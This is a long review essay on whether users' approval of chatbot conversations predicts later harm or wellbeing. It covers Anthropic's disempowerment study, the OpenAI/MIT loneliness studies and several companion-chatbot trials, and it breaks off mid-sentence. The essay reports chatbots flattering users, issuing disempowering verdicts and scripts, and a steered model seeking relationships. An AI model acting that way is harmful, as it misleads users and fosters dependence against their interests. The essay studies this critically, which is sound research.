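Regret voiced in the same conversation has advantages as an outcome measure. It comes from the person affected, it concerns something that has happened, and the researcher doesn't need to match the conversation with a survey or outside record. In the December sample, the users who regretted their actions had mostly sent messages to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. They reported being blocked, being rejected or having quarrels get worse.

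But the measure misses most of what happens after a conversation. The record of the woman's thumbs-up would contain only the turns before the message she rated, so it could not include anything she wrote after her friend's curt reply. Her disappointment would enter the data only if she returned to the same conversation, told Claude about it and then rated a later reply. That rating would probably be a thumbs-down, but she would be judging with hindsight. The study compares the ratings of different conversations, some with signs of regret and most without. It does not link a user's first reaction to the same user's later regret, so it cannot show whether in-the-moment approval predicts a delayed outcome.

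Her complaint would also be missing from the data if she made it in a new conversation or to her sister. Privacy restrictions prevented the researchers from following a person across conversations. They conclude that their figures for actualised disempowerment are probably a lower bound, and stress that actualised value-judgement distortion may have occurred even though they found none. People can take on someone else's values gradually and recognise it only years later, if at all.

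Classification errors could push the figures in the other direction. The December rate for actualised action distortion, 0.018%, implies about 270 conversations out of 1.5 million. These came from roughly 13,000 that Opus had already marked as having moderate or severe potential for that distortion. If Opus wrongly found regret in only 1% of those 13,000, about 130 of the 270 cases would be false. Sharma and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.016% to 0.021%, but this accounts only for sampling error. They also compared the severity ratings with human labels, and over 95% were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels, and an error of one level can move a conversation from mild to moderate and so into the group whose user ratings they compared with the baseline.

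The descriptions of what users went through are based on even fewer cases, about 50 each for actualised belief distortion and actualised action distortion. A language model wrote these summaries, with instructions to include illustrative phrases but not verbatim quotations. Lines such as "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things", which The Decoder and others have repeated as users' words, are therefore best read as the model's paraphrases. Sharma and colleagues also observed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

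The summary of false beliefs includes financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble, and most users still held the beliefs. The summary describes the December sample, but the high ratings for actualised belief distortion come from the other set. The study therefore does not show that the people who suffered these harms gave their conversations a thumbs-up, though some may have.

Some users presumably return to report good outcomes, for example that the message worked and the friend is coming to dinner. Sharma and colleagues did not count these reports because they were studying disempowerment. Without that count, nobody can tell whether the conversations users liked led to regret more often than to satisfaction. A classifier that detected both kinds of report would allow this comparison among users who come back, but those who never do would still be missing from the data.

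### Whether people want to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings of conversations with disempowerment potential. Users may like something in the short term that is bad for them in the long term, which would point to a weakness in training on short-term preferences. Or the ratings may reflect what they call "a robust human desire to defer". People often want someone else to decide, and may still want that when they look back.

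Their definitions allow for this. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since children properly defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They are concerned with deference that leads people to false beliefs, values that are not their own, or actions they would not endorse. In the conversations they studied, users usually asked Claude for a verdict or a script. Anthropic says these users handed over their judgement voluntarily, and Claude obliged when it could have directed the question back to them.

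If people are trading their long-term interests for comfort, many of those who approved should later regret it, whereas if they simply wanted to be told what to do, most should remain content and their thumbs-up was accurate. The study cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it observes later regret only among the few who voice it in the same conversation. The explanations may also apply to different cases. Wanting to be told which task to start with is a reason to approve of a decisive answer, but it does not justify an answer that confirms a delusion.

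### The preference-model test

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether training would reinforce disempowering answers. They tested one of Anthropic's reward models (they call it a preference model), which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N answers and the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N gives the preference model more influence, so if it scored disempowering answers higher, their share among the kept answers should rise with N.

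The share neither rose nor fell substantially. The preference model did not strongly favor disempowering answers, although users' thumbs ratings alone might suggest that it would, and it did not reliably select against them either. The conversations were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often Claude gives such answers in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues also found that the model grading the answers sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason.

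In one of the paper's examples, wanting to defer to the assistant looks reasonable. At one o'clock, a user with a report due at five has not eaten, feels too tired to think, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat something immediately, rest for ten minutes and then work on the report for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The grader classified the decisive answer as supporting disempowerment. The preference model scored it at 0.838, against −0.139 for the alternative. Many users would probably prefer the decisive answer too, and they seem unlikely to regret following it by the evening.

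The risk is greater when the decision concerns another person, because the user often describes only one side of a quarrel. In a separate study of conversations in which people asked for guidance, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. It used the situations in which this happened most to create training data for Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. These rates describe Claude's answers rather than their results, and a less flattering answer may still produce a message that the friend dislikes.

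## The 2025 OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT use and loneliness

The Claude study could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab instead gave ChatGPT users questionnaires, which in one of their two 2025 studies included scales of loneliness and social contact. The researchers linked the answers to the time people spent with ChatGPT and to affective cues in their conversations, but in neither study did they link them to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

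*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised controlled trial. The same eleven people wrote both papers, four at OpenAI and seven at MIT.

### Affective cues on the platform

The platform study uses 25 automated classifiers. Each is a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure after reading a conversation. Five broad questions cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The other twenty are about specific cues. Twelve of these concern the user's messages, such as whether the user seeks support or uses affectionate language. Six concern the assistant's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey", and two concern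 an exchange between user and assistant.

Phang and colleagues gave the language model a specific question only if it had already answered yes to a related broad one. This saved a lot of computing, since most conversations have little emotional content. They ran about 36 million classifications on over 3 million conversations, or about 12 per conversation instead of 25. But the shortcut also misses some cues. If a user calls ChatGPT "darling" in an otherwise unemotional conversation about a pancake recipe, the endearment will probably go uncounted.

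The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and analysed only conversations in English. They treat the results as general patterns rather than precise readings of individual conversations. When the model classifies messages one at a time, a single positive message marks the whole conversation, so longer conversations have more chances of a false positive. Phang and colleagues ran a separate analysis that adjusts for this. For the platform data, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole, which may have reduced the problem.

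The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model listens to the user's speech and replies aloud. They expected live speech to encourage affective use more than typing. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most classifiers gave a positive result 3 to 10 times as often for voice as for text. However, users had chosen whether to speak or type. Someone who wants to talk about a break-up may prefer to do it aloud, so the difference may reflect the people and their purposes more than the technology. The rates were also slightly higher for the older voice mode, which converts speech to text and back, than for Advanced Voice Mode.

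### Power users, the survey and three months of tracking

Phang and colleagues compared power users with control users. Power users were those who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of Advanced Voice messages sent on a given day. The researchers updated this list continually, and anyone who entered it stayed on it for the rest of the study. The control users were a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users, so they don't represent ChatGPT users in general, many of whom only type.

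In mid-November 2024, OpenAI used a pop-up on the ChatGPT website to invite both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions. It received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from control users and 1,743 from power users. The survey was mainly meant to find out whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, and most questions asked how far they agreed with statements about it. The last asked whether their desire to interact with other people had changed.

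Power users and control users gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find chatting with it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also reported slightly more distress when the chatbot's voice or personality changed. Control users relied on it a little more for information and casual conversation. As with thumbs ratings, the answers come only from people who chose to give them.

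The researchers could link survey answers to conversations through an internal identifier, but only about 400 users, roughly a tenth of those who answered, had both a survey response and classified conversations. This may be partly because the survey appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices. Phang and colleagues report that the classifier results correlated with the survey answers, which suggests that the classifiers detect something users also recognise in themselves. But with 400 people, a percentage has a margin of error of up to 5 points, and the margin is wider for the few who regard ChatGPT as a friend.

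The link also does not show how things turned out later, because the survey asked people how they currently saw ChatGPT and did not measure their loneliness before and after a period of use. A user who often asked ChatGPT for comfort might agree that it helps her cope with difficult situations. Her answer would show that her opinion of the conversations matches their content, but not whether she was coping better than she would have without them.

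Phang and colleagues also tracked about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode over three months. Any trend in their use is hard to interpret because the study selected them for heavy use. A woman who is ill in bed might talk to ChatGPT all day on Tuesday and join the group, then use it much less once she is back at work. This is regression to the mean, in which people picked for an extreme value tend to be closer to their usual level when measured again. A fall in use after joining the group would therefore not show that people had tired of the chatbot, and a group whose use stayed level might include many people whose habit was growing.

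In the platform data, a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of most affective cues. An average over all users can therefore hide what happens to the most intensive users, and a survey of a few hundred typical users would include hardly any of them. But the tracking covered only their conversations. If a user stops mentioning loneliness after two months, she may have made friends or moved to another chatbot.

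### The four-week trial

The trial measured a delayed outcome. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, for a total of nine conditions with about 109 people each.

One version was ordinary ChatGPT, restricted to text. The other two were voice chatbots, one instructed to behave more professionally and the other to be more emotionally engaging in both tone and content. Participants in the open-ended condition could talk about anything. Those in the personal condition received a new prompt each day, such as a request to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal prompts covered subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

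The results cover the 981 people who completed the trial, out of 2,539 recruited. Their average age was 40, and about half were women. Almost half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but 70% had never used its voice mode and 72% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika. Most participants had not sought out a chatbot for company, so the trial might miss effects on people who do.

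Participants filled in questionnaires at the start, daily, weekly and at the end. The daily questions were about their mood. The main outcomes were four self-reported scales. Two of these were about the chatbot itself, and participants first answered them after a week of using it.

| Scale | What a higher score means | Range | First average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling lonelier and more isolated | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
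| Socialising | More contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | More distress when separated from the chatbot and a stronger sense of needing it | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | More excessive or compulsive use, with harm to other parts of life | 1 to 5 (1 to 4 in one passage) | 1.20 |

Loneliness and socialising have separate scales because people can be lonely in company or content on their own. Average scores for dependence and problematic use were close to the lowest possible, so few participants had much of either and the scores had little room to improve.

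Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the researchers had asked for. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to almost 28. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes, so many of its members used the chatbot less than asked. The voice groups averaged 5.6 minutes with the neutral chatbot and 6.2 with the engaging one. Open-ended conversations also lasted longer than conversations from prompts.

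### The March and October versions

The first version of the trial paper, dated 25 March 2025, reported benefits of voice. The abstract of the October revision, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, says the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Both versions used the same participants, so the difference must come from the analysis.

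| | March 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main model adjusts for | Starting score, age, gender and daily time with the chatbot | Starting score, age and gender |
| Voice compared with text | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use | No significant effect |
| Personal compared with open-ended conversation | More loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use | Less dependence, at the edge of significance; no significant effect on loneliness |
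| More daily use | Worse on all four scales | Worse outcomes, whatever the condition |

In March, Fang and colleagues estimated that people who used the neutral voice ended 0.04 points lower on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4 than people who used text, and people who used the engaging voice ended 0.03 points lower. These differences are tiny, about 5% of the spread between participants at the start. The differences in dependence were larger, at 0.07 points for the neutral voice and 0.11 for the engaging voice. All these estimates compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot.

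That adjustment is a problem because the chatbot's voice affected how long people talked. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so comparing their final scores shows the effect of the version they received. But the groups may no longer be alike when the comparison is limited to people with equal daily time. Someone who types to a chatbot for six minutes a day is well above the average for text users, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for six minutes is typical of that group. The first person may be keener on the chatbot, or lonelier, and a difference that existed anyway would be mistaken for an effect of the voice.

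Adjusting for time also removes part of the effect a developer would want to know about. If an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them lonelier, the added loneliness is an effect of the voice. In the March figures, more daily time went with more loneliness, with a coefficient of 0.03. The paper's charts measure time in minutes a day. If the coefficient does too, the engaging-voice group's extra 1.8 minutes would go with about 0.05 points more loneliness, more than cancelling the 0.03-point benefit. A model without daily time would then find almost no difference between the groups, as the October version did.

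The March abstract says that the voice chatbots "initially appeared beneficial" but that the advantages diminished at high usage. This finding comes from comparing light and heavy users at the end of the trial, so "initially" does not mean that people felt better in the first week and worse by the fourth. Among heavier users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. Phang and colleagues also report better wellbeing with voice "when controlling for usage duration", so their summary of the trial depends on the same adjustment for usage.

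Dropping daily time was probably not the only change to the analysis. The body of the revised paper still describes one effect of the conditions as significant: people assigned to personal conversations ended less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned to open-ended ones. The estimate is −0.09 points (standard error 0.044, p = 0.05). In March it was −0.06 with a p-value of 0.004, which implies a standard error of about 0.02. Dropping daily time could easily shift the estimate. But it could double the standard error only if time had explained more than three-quarters of the variation in dependence that the rest of the model left unexplained, which is unlikely. Fang and colleagues may also have changed how they calculate standard errors, for example how they account for repeated measurements of the same person.

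A single borderline result deserves little weight. The trial compared two voice chatbots with text, and two kinds of prompt with open-ended conversation, on each of four scales, which makes 16 comparisons. Even if none of the conditions had any effect, we would expect about one of the 16 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The statement in the abstract is therefore a fair summary, but it doesn't mean that voice and conversation type make no difference. With a standard error of 0.044, the trial could not reliably detect a difference in dependence much smaller than a tenth of a point.

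### Heavier use and worse outcomes

The revised paper still reports that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. The March version gives the size of these associations after adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and condition. More daily time with the chatbot was associated with higher loneliness (0.03), less socialising (−0.05), more emotional dependence (0.10) and more problematic use (0.04), all with p-values below 0.0001.

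If these coefficients are points per daily minute, a person who talked to ChatGPT for three minutes a day longer than someone with the same starting scores would end about 0.1 points lonelier and 0.3 points more dependent. If the researchers standardised daily time first, the difference per minute would be smaller. With either unit, relative to how much people differed at the start, the link with dependence was between three and four times as strong as the link with loneliness, and the link with problematic use was almost as strong as the link with dependence.

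This is partly because of what the scales measure. The problematic-use scale includes questions about excessive use, so we should expect the heaviest users to score higher on it. Dependence includes feeling a need for the chatbot, and people who feel that need tend to use it. Loneliness and contact with friends are better tests of whether heavy use goes with a worse life outside the conversation, and their link to heavy use was weaker.

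The link may also come mainly from a small group. Most participants used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, but some used it much longer, and Phang and colleagues highlight the top tenth, about 98 people in the trial. A straight line fitted to such data can depend heavily on the heaviest users. Outcomes may barely differ between people who use the chatbot for three minutes a day and those who use it for eight, and the people who use it for 20 may differ from the rest in many ways.

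Low usage figures may reflect how closely participants followed instructions as much as how much they wanted to use ChatGPT. The researchers asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day, so a participant who averaged three was doing less than instructed. People who do less than a study asks might be busier or more sociable than those who comply, and either difference would make low use look healthy.

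### Which way the causation runs

The researchers assigned the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. The simplest alternative explanation is therefore that loneliness leads to use, rather than the reverse. Adjusting for participants' starting loneliness only partly addresses this, because their loneliness could change during the study for other reasons. For example, a participant whose flatmate moves out in the second week might spend his evenings talking to ChatGPT and report more loneliness at the end of the month, and his data would look the same as if the chatbot had made him lonelier.

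Regression to the mean can produce a similar result even if nobody's life changes. A loneliness score varies from day to day around a person's usual level. Imagine that heavy users' usual level is 2.5 and light users' is 2.0, and take one person from each group who scored 2.25 at the start. The heavy user was less lonely than usual that day and the light user was lonelier than usual, so both will probably drift back towards their usual level. In the trial, a one-point difference in starting loneliness went with a 0.88-point difference at the end. Applied within each group, that figure predicts a final score of about 2.28 for the heavy user and 2.22 for the light user. In the model, this gap of 0.06 would appear as an effect of chatbot use, even though chatbot use had no effect. The two usual levels are invented, but if the coefficient of 0.03 is per minute, 0.06 is the difference the March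 model associates with two extra minutes of use a day.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a longer study published in Psychological Science, repeatedly measured loneliness and chatbot use in more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries over 12 months. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use then tended to report more isolation. This suggests a cycle, but increased use predicted more isolation only when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more use later, but use did not significantly predict any change in connection.

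The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is thus somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The panel also gives some evidence against the flatmate story, since a major life event did not predict an increase in chatbot use at the next measurement. But the measurements were four months apart, and a man who relied on a chatbot for three weeks after his flatmate left might have stopped by then.

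Not every study finds that heavier use goes with more loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that in a seven-day experiment with a companion chatbot, loneliness fell more among participants who sent more messages. The result was barely significant (p = 0.046), the analysis was exploratory, and message length made no detectable difference. The result also has the same weakness as the one from the OpenAI and MIT trial, because participants chose how much to write. People who were already starting to feel better may have had more energy for chatting.

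Heavy use may also mean different things for different people. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, who also worked on the OpenAI and MIT studies, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Problematic use did, along with neuroticism and the size of a person's social network. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a study in Guangzhou, found that people who used a chatbot for company tended to be less lonely, but that among them, those who were more emotionally dependent on it tended to be lonelier. Both studies measured everything at one time, so neither can show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. They do suggest that time spent is a crude measure. Half an hour a day might be a pleasant habit for a widower who sees his daughter every afternoon,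 but a bad sign for someone who has stopped answering the phone.

### What the trial can say about causation

The trial assigned the engaging voice at random, and that group talked for 1.8 minutes a day longer than the text group. If each extra minute raised dependence by 0.10 points, the engaging-voice group should have ended about 0.18 points more dependent. That is about four times the standard error in the October version for a comparison between groups of similar size, so the trial should have detected it. The revised analysis found no significant effect of voice. Either much of the link between time and dependence isn't causal, or the engaging voice reduced dependence in some other way that offset the extra minutes. This calculation again assumes that the coefficient is per minute, and if it isn't, the expected difference could be too small to detect.

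The same check is of little use for loneliness. Even if the whole link between time and loneliness were causal, an extra 1.8 minutes would raise loneliness by about 0.05 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. The lack of a difference between the voice and text groups is therefore weak evidence that long conversations don't make people lonelier.

The trial also cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. In the March version, loneliness and socialising each fell by 0.02 points over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season might account for both changes. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, mentions the missing comparison group but also reports that both studies found ChatGPT use associated with reduced loneliness. Only the trial measured loneliness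 on a scale over time, and its 0.02-point drop could well have happened without a chatbot.

A trial can include a group that doesn't use a chatbot. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) had some of their 296 students write a short journal entry each day instead of talking to a chatbot or another student. Adding such a group to the ChatGPT trial would have let researchers measure the overall effect of the daily conversations. To learn about heavy use, they would also have to vary the amount at random, for example by asking some participants for five minutes a day and others for 30, and then compare the groups as assigned, even if some people didn't comply. This would still not reproduce the situation of people who choose to talk for hours, and researchers could hardly assign people to become dependent on a chatbot.

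### Daily mood and liking for the chatbot

The daily mood questions were the trial's closest thing to a repeated, immediate record of how participants felt. Mood isn't the same as approval, since a participant may be cheerful because of the weather. But the answers could help test whether people who feel good while using a chatbot are also better off weeks later. The main models of the final outcomes in the March and October versions don't include daily mood, so the headline results don't test this.

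Cheerful people tend to report good days and low loneliness whatever the chatbot does, so a useful analysis would have to separate temperament from any benefit of the sessions. Researchers could compare each participant's mood with that person's usual level, then check whether loneliness fell after a run of better days. The weekly questionnaires would help show which came first, if they measured loneliness.

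In the revised version of the trial's paper, Fang and colleagues report that participants who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction to it (roughly, liked its company more), had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. These attitudes are broader than a thumbs-up, but they are the closest measure of approval that either study relates to a later scale. The result suggests that people who think well of a chatbot may fare worse with it, but the trial did not assign trust or liking at random, and the dependence scale partly measures the same feeling. A participant who enjoys the chatbot's company is more likely to say that she would miss it, which raises her dependence score even if she sees her friends as often as before.

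## Other trials and panel studies of companion chatbots

The OpenAI and MIT trial did not compare people's ratings of individual conversations with their later loneliness. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a British trial that collected a rating after every conversation and wellbeing scores before and after a month of use. This trial is probably the best evidence so far on whether a chatbot that people enjoy as company also does them good.

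### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and her colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend its user. At one extreme it joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and expressed interest in the relationship, while at the other it was formal and distant.

They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers changed these lists in one of the model's middle layers:

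h′ = h + λv.

Here h is the model's own list, v is a fixed list that the researchers trained on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding answers, and λ sets the strength. They used five values of λ from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest). At 0, the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. Written instructions could produce similar behaviour, but users can often undo them by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. The median model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28 on the same scale, so ordinary chatbots are already somewhat relationship-seeking.

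The 2,028 participants were UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started finished the study. The table compares people assigned a relationship-seeking version (λ above 0) with those assigned a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

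| Measure | When participants answered | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | After each conversation | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0 to 100) | After each conversation | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | After each conversation | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0 to 100) | Each Friday | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | End of the month | +5.8 |
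| Emotional health | End of the month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | End of the month | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The two health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Their confidence intervals are narrow, so the trial rules out all but very small effects. A developer who chose between these versions by how much users liked them would pick the relationship-seeking one, and users would be no better or worse off after a month. Liking differed clearly between the versions but the health scores hardly did, so liking failed as a surrogate by Prentice's standard. Helpfulness ratings did better because, like the health scores, they showed no difference between the versions.

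In the first session, people assigned to emotional topics found the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable than people assigned to politics did. By the end of the month, their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower, a tiny difference but in the opposite direction from the first ratings.

To find out whether emotional conversations were harmful or just less helpful than political ones, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group's health was about the same as that of the people who had talked to it once, and the political group's was 0.09 standard deviations better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time away from something more useful. But they did not assign people to the two studies at random, and their confidence interval for the 0.09 runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which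 looks like a misprint. People who have just spent a month examining their problems may also answer wellbeing questions more gloomily.

All these results compare groups, so they do not show whether the people who liked their chatbot most also ended the month in better health. The trial's 37,556 sets of ratings would allow that analysis. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so users may have liked it more partly because it flattered them.

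### Enjoying and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he no longer much enjoys. Kirk and colleagues looked for a similar separation between liking and wanting in their participants.

People's enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions faded over time. In the first session, people found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people continue to enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot. An earlier three-week study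 of the chatbot Mitsuku, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise in the paper discussed below, also found that people's attraction to it declined.

The evidence that participants came to want the chatbot more is weaker. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with warmer ones. But the rise came mainly on the last Friday, when the conversations were ending for good. People may be sad to leave a chatbot without wanting it more than they did two weeks earlier, and some may have been sad that the paid study was ending.

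The intention to seek AI companionship is a more direct measure of wanting. Relationship-seeking versions raised it after a month of use but not after a single conversation. Participants could also choose to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took a little time. About 44% did, but the rate was not significantly higher for warm versions than for cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their individual liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23.0% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. Both rose in 45.2%, both fell in 18.1%, and only liking rose in 13.8%. So wanting rose in 77% of the people whose liking rose and in 56% of those whose liking fell, which means the two tended to rise together. Rising wanting with falling liking was somewhat more common with relationship-seeking versions, with one extra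 case for every 23 people (p = 0.025, one-sided). These trends cover only four weeks in people who used a chatbot for a few minutes a day, so "dependency" is a strong word for them.

### Replika and word games

Even the participants with the coldest version talked to a chatbot, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that did not. The researchers assigned 183 people recruited online either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in screenshots as proof and averaged 6.6 days a week. The analysis covers the 155 who finished.

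After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on an 18-question scale of social health, which covers friendships, family and belonging. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Most effects in this field are smaller than that, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

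Participants also rated how human-like they found the chatbot, for example whether it could feel pain or love, and how much it had harmed or helped their relationships with other people. Those who found it more human-like thought it had helped more, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day, but their social health scores did not differ significantly from other participants' scores. The helpfulness question is close to an approval rating, although it covers weeks rather than one session. In this study, participants with a favourable opinion of the chatbot showed no visible improvement in their social lives.

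Guingrich and Graziano propose that people who want company tend to see the chatbot as human-like, and that seeing it this way makes it affect their relationships. Their statistical model fits that account, but it relies on the effects participants believed the chatbot had. Participants also rated how human-like the chatbot was in the same surveys, so anyone fond of Replika could score highly on both measures. Among the word-game players, those who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported more effect on their social lives (correlation 0.33), which suggests that some people give higher answers in general.

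On days 7 and 14, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game group (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5). By day 21 the difference had disappeared. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a wish to connect with other people, but the questions were about wanting someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and a chatbot might satisfy all three.

Four weeks after the study, only 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they were still using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is some evidence against the idea that a few weeks with a companion chatbot make most people want to keep using it. It is also a measure of reported use, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured intended use. But Wordle is an unusually habit-forming game to compare Replika with, and the six people who were still using Replika may matter more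 than the majority who stopped.

### Chatbots built to improve wellbeing

Replika is meant to be a companion, while the Flourish app is meant to make people happier, partly by encouraging them to connect with other people. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, discusses it and suggests an activity, such as writing down three good things or paying somebody a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the app on 486 students at three American colleges in autumn 2024. They randomly gave half the students the app, asking them to use it at least two days a week, and put the rest on a waiting list. All the students took surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks.

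Students with the app gained more in positive mood, belonging and resilience than the other group. By week 6 the difference in positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness, measured on a three-question scale, fell in both groups over the term, but by about 0.15 points more among students with the app. Mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing held steady among students with the app and declined in the other group. The app had no significant effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

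Six of the eight main measures showed a significant benefit, more than chance would normally produce. But all six p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and the measures overlap, so students who felt generally good about taking part could have scored better on several at once. The students knew whether they had the app. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it.

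It is also unclear how much students used Sunnie. Cachia and colleagues report an average of 3.49 days a week and call this a sign of the app's appeal. But their figures for the three two-week periods add up to 15.9 days, or about 2.6 a week, and only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout. Users can rate their conversations with Sunnie, so the company may well have the ratings needed to link approval to these outcomes. To protect students' privacy, the researchers chose not to collect data from the app's servers and relied on what students copied from their activity logs.

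The result might have been different if the students on the waiting list had been given something to do. Li and colleagues included a journal-writing group in their two-week experiment. They also designed their chatbot, Sam, to be supportive, using principles from research on relationships. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, loneliness fell most among participants who texted another student, and Sam reduced loneliness no more than journal writing did.

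Some experiments are more favourable to companion chatbots. In the week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, participants felt less lonely after each daily session than just before it, and on most days less lonely than the control group. Loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, so the chatbot doesn't explain all of the longer trend, and the analysis excluded anyone who missed a day. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes an experiment in which the Replika group was less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. This result deserves a careful replication because the follow-up was much longer than in the other experiments.

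### Panel studies and the direction of cause

A panel study surveys the same people several times without assigning them to anything. Researchers often analyse the answers with a cross-lagged model, which predicts each later score from both earlier ones. For loneliness L and chatbot use C at two surveys, leaving out constants and error terms, it is

L₂ = aL₁ + bC₁

C₂ = cC₁ + dL₁.

If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely at the first survey, those who used chatbots more were lonelier at the second. If d is positive, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. Both can be true at once, but detecting that takes more than one survey.

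Like the estimates from the OpenAI and MIT trial, this simple version is vulnerable to regression to the mean, which can make b positive even if chatbots have no effect. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, discusses a version with a "random intercept", an estimate of each person's usual level. It asks whether people who use a chatbot more than they usually do are later lonelier than they usually are. Take an invented user called Joan:

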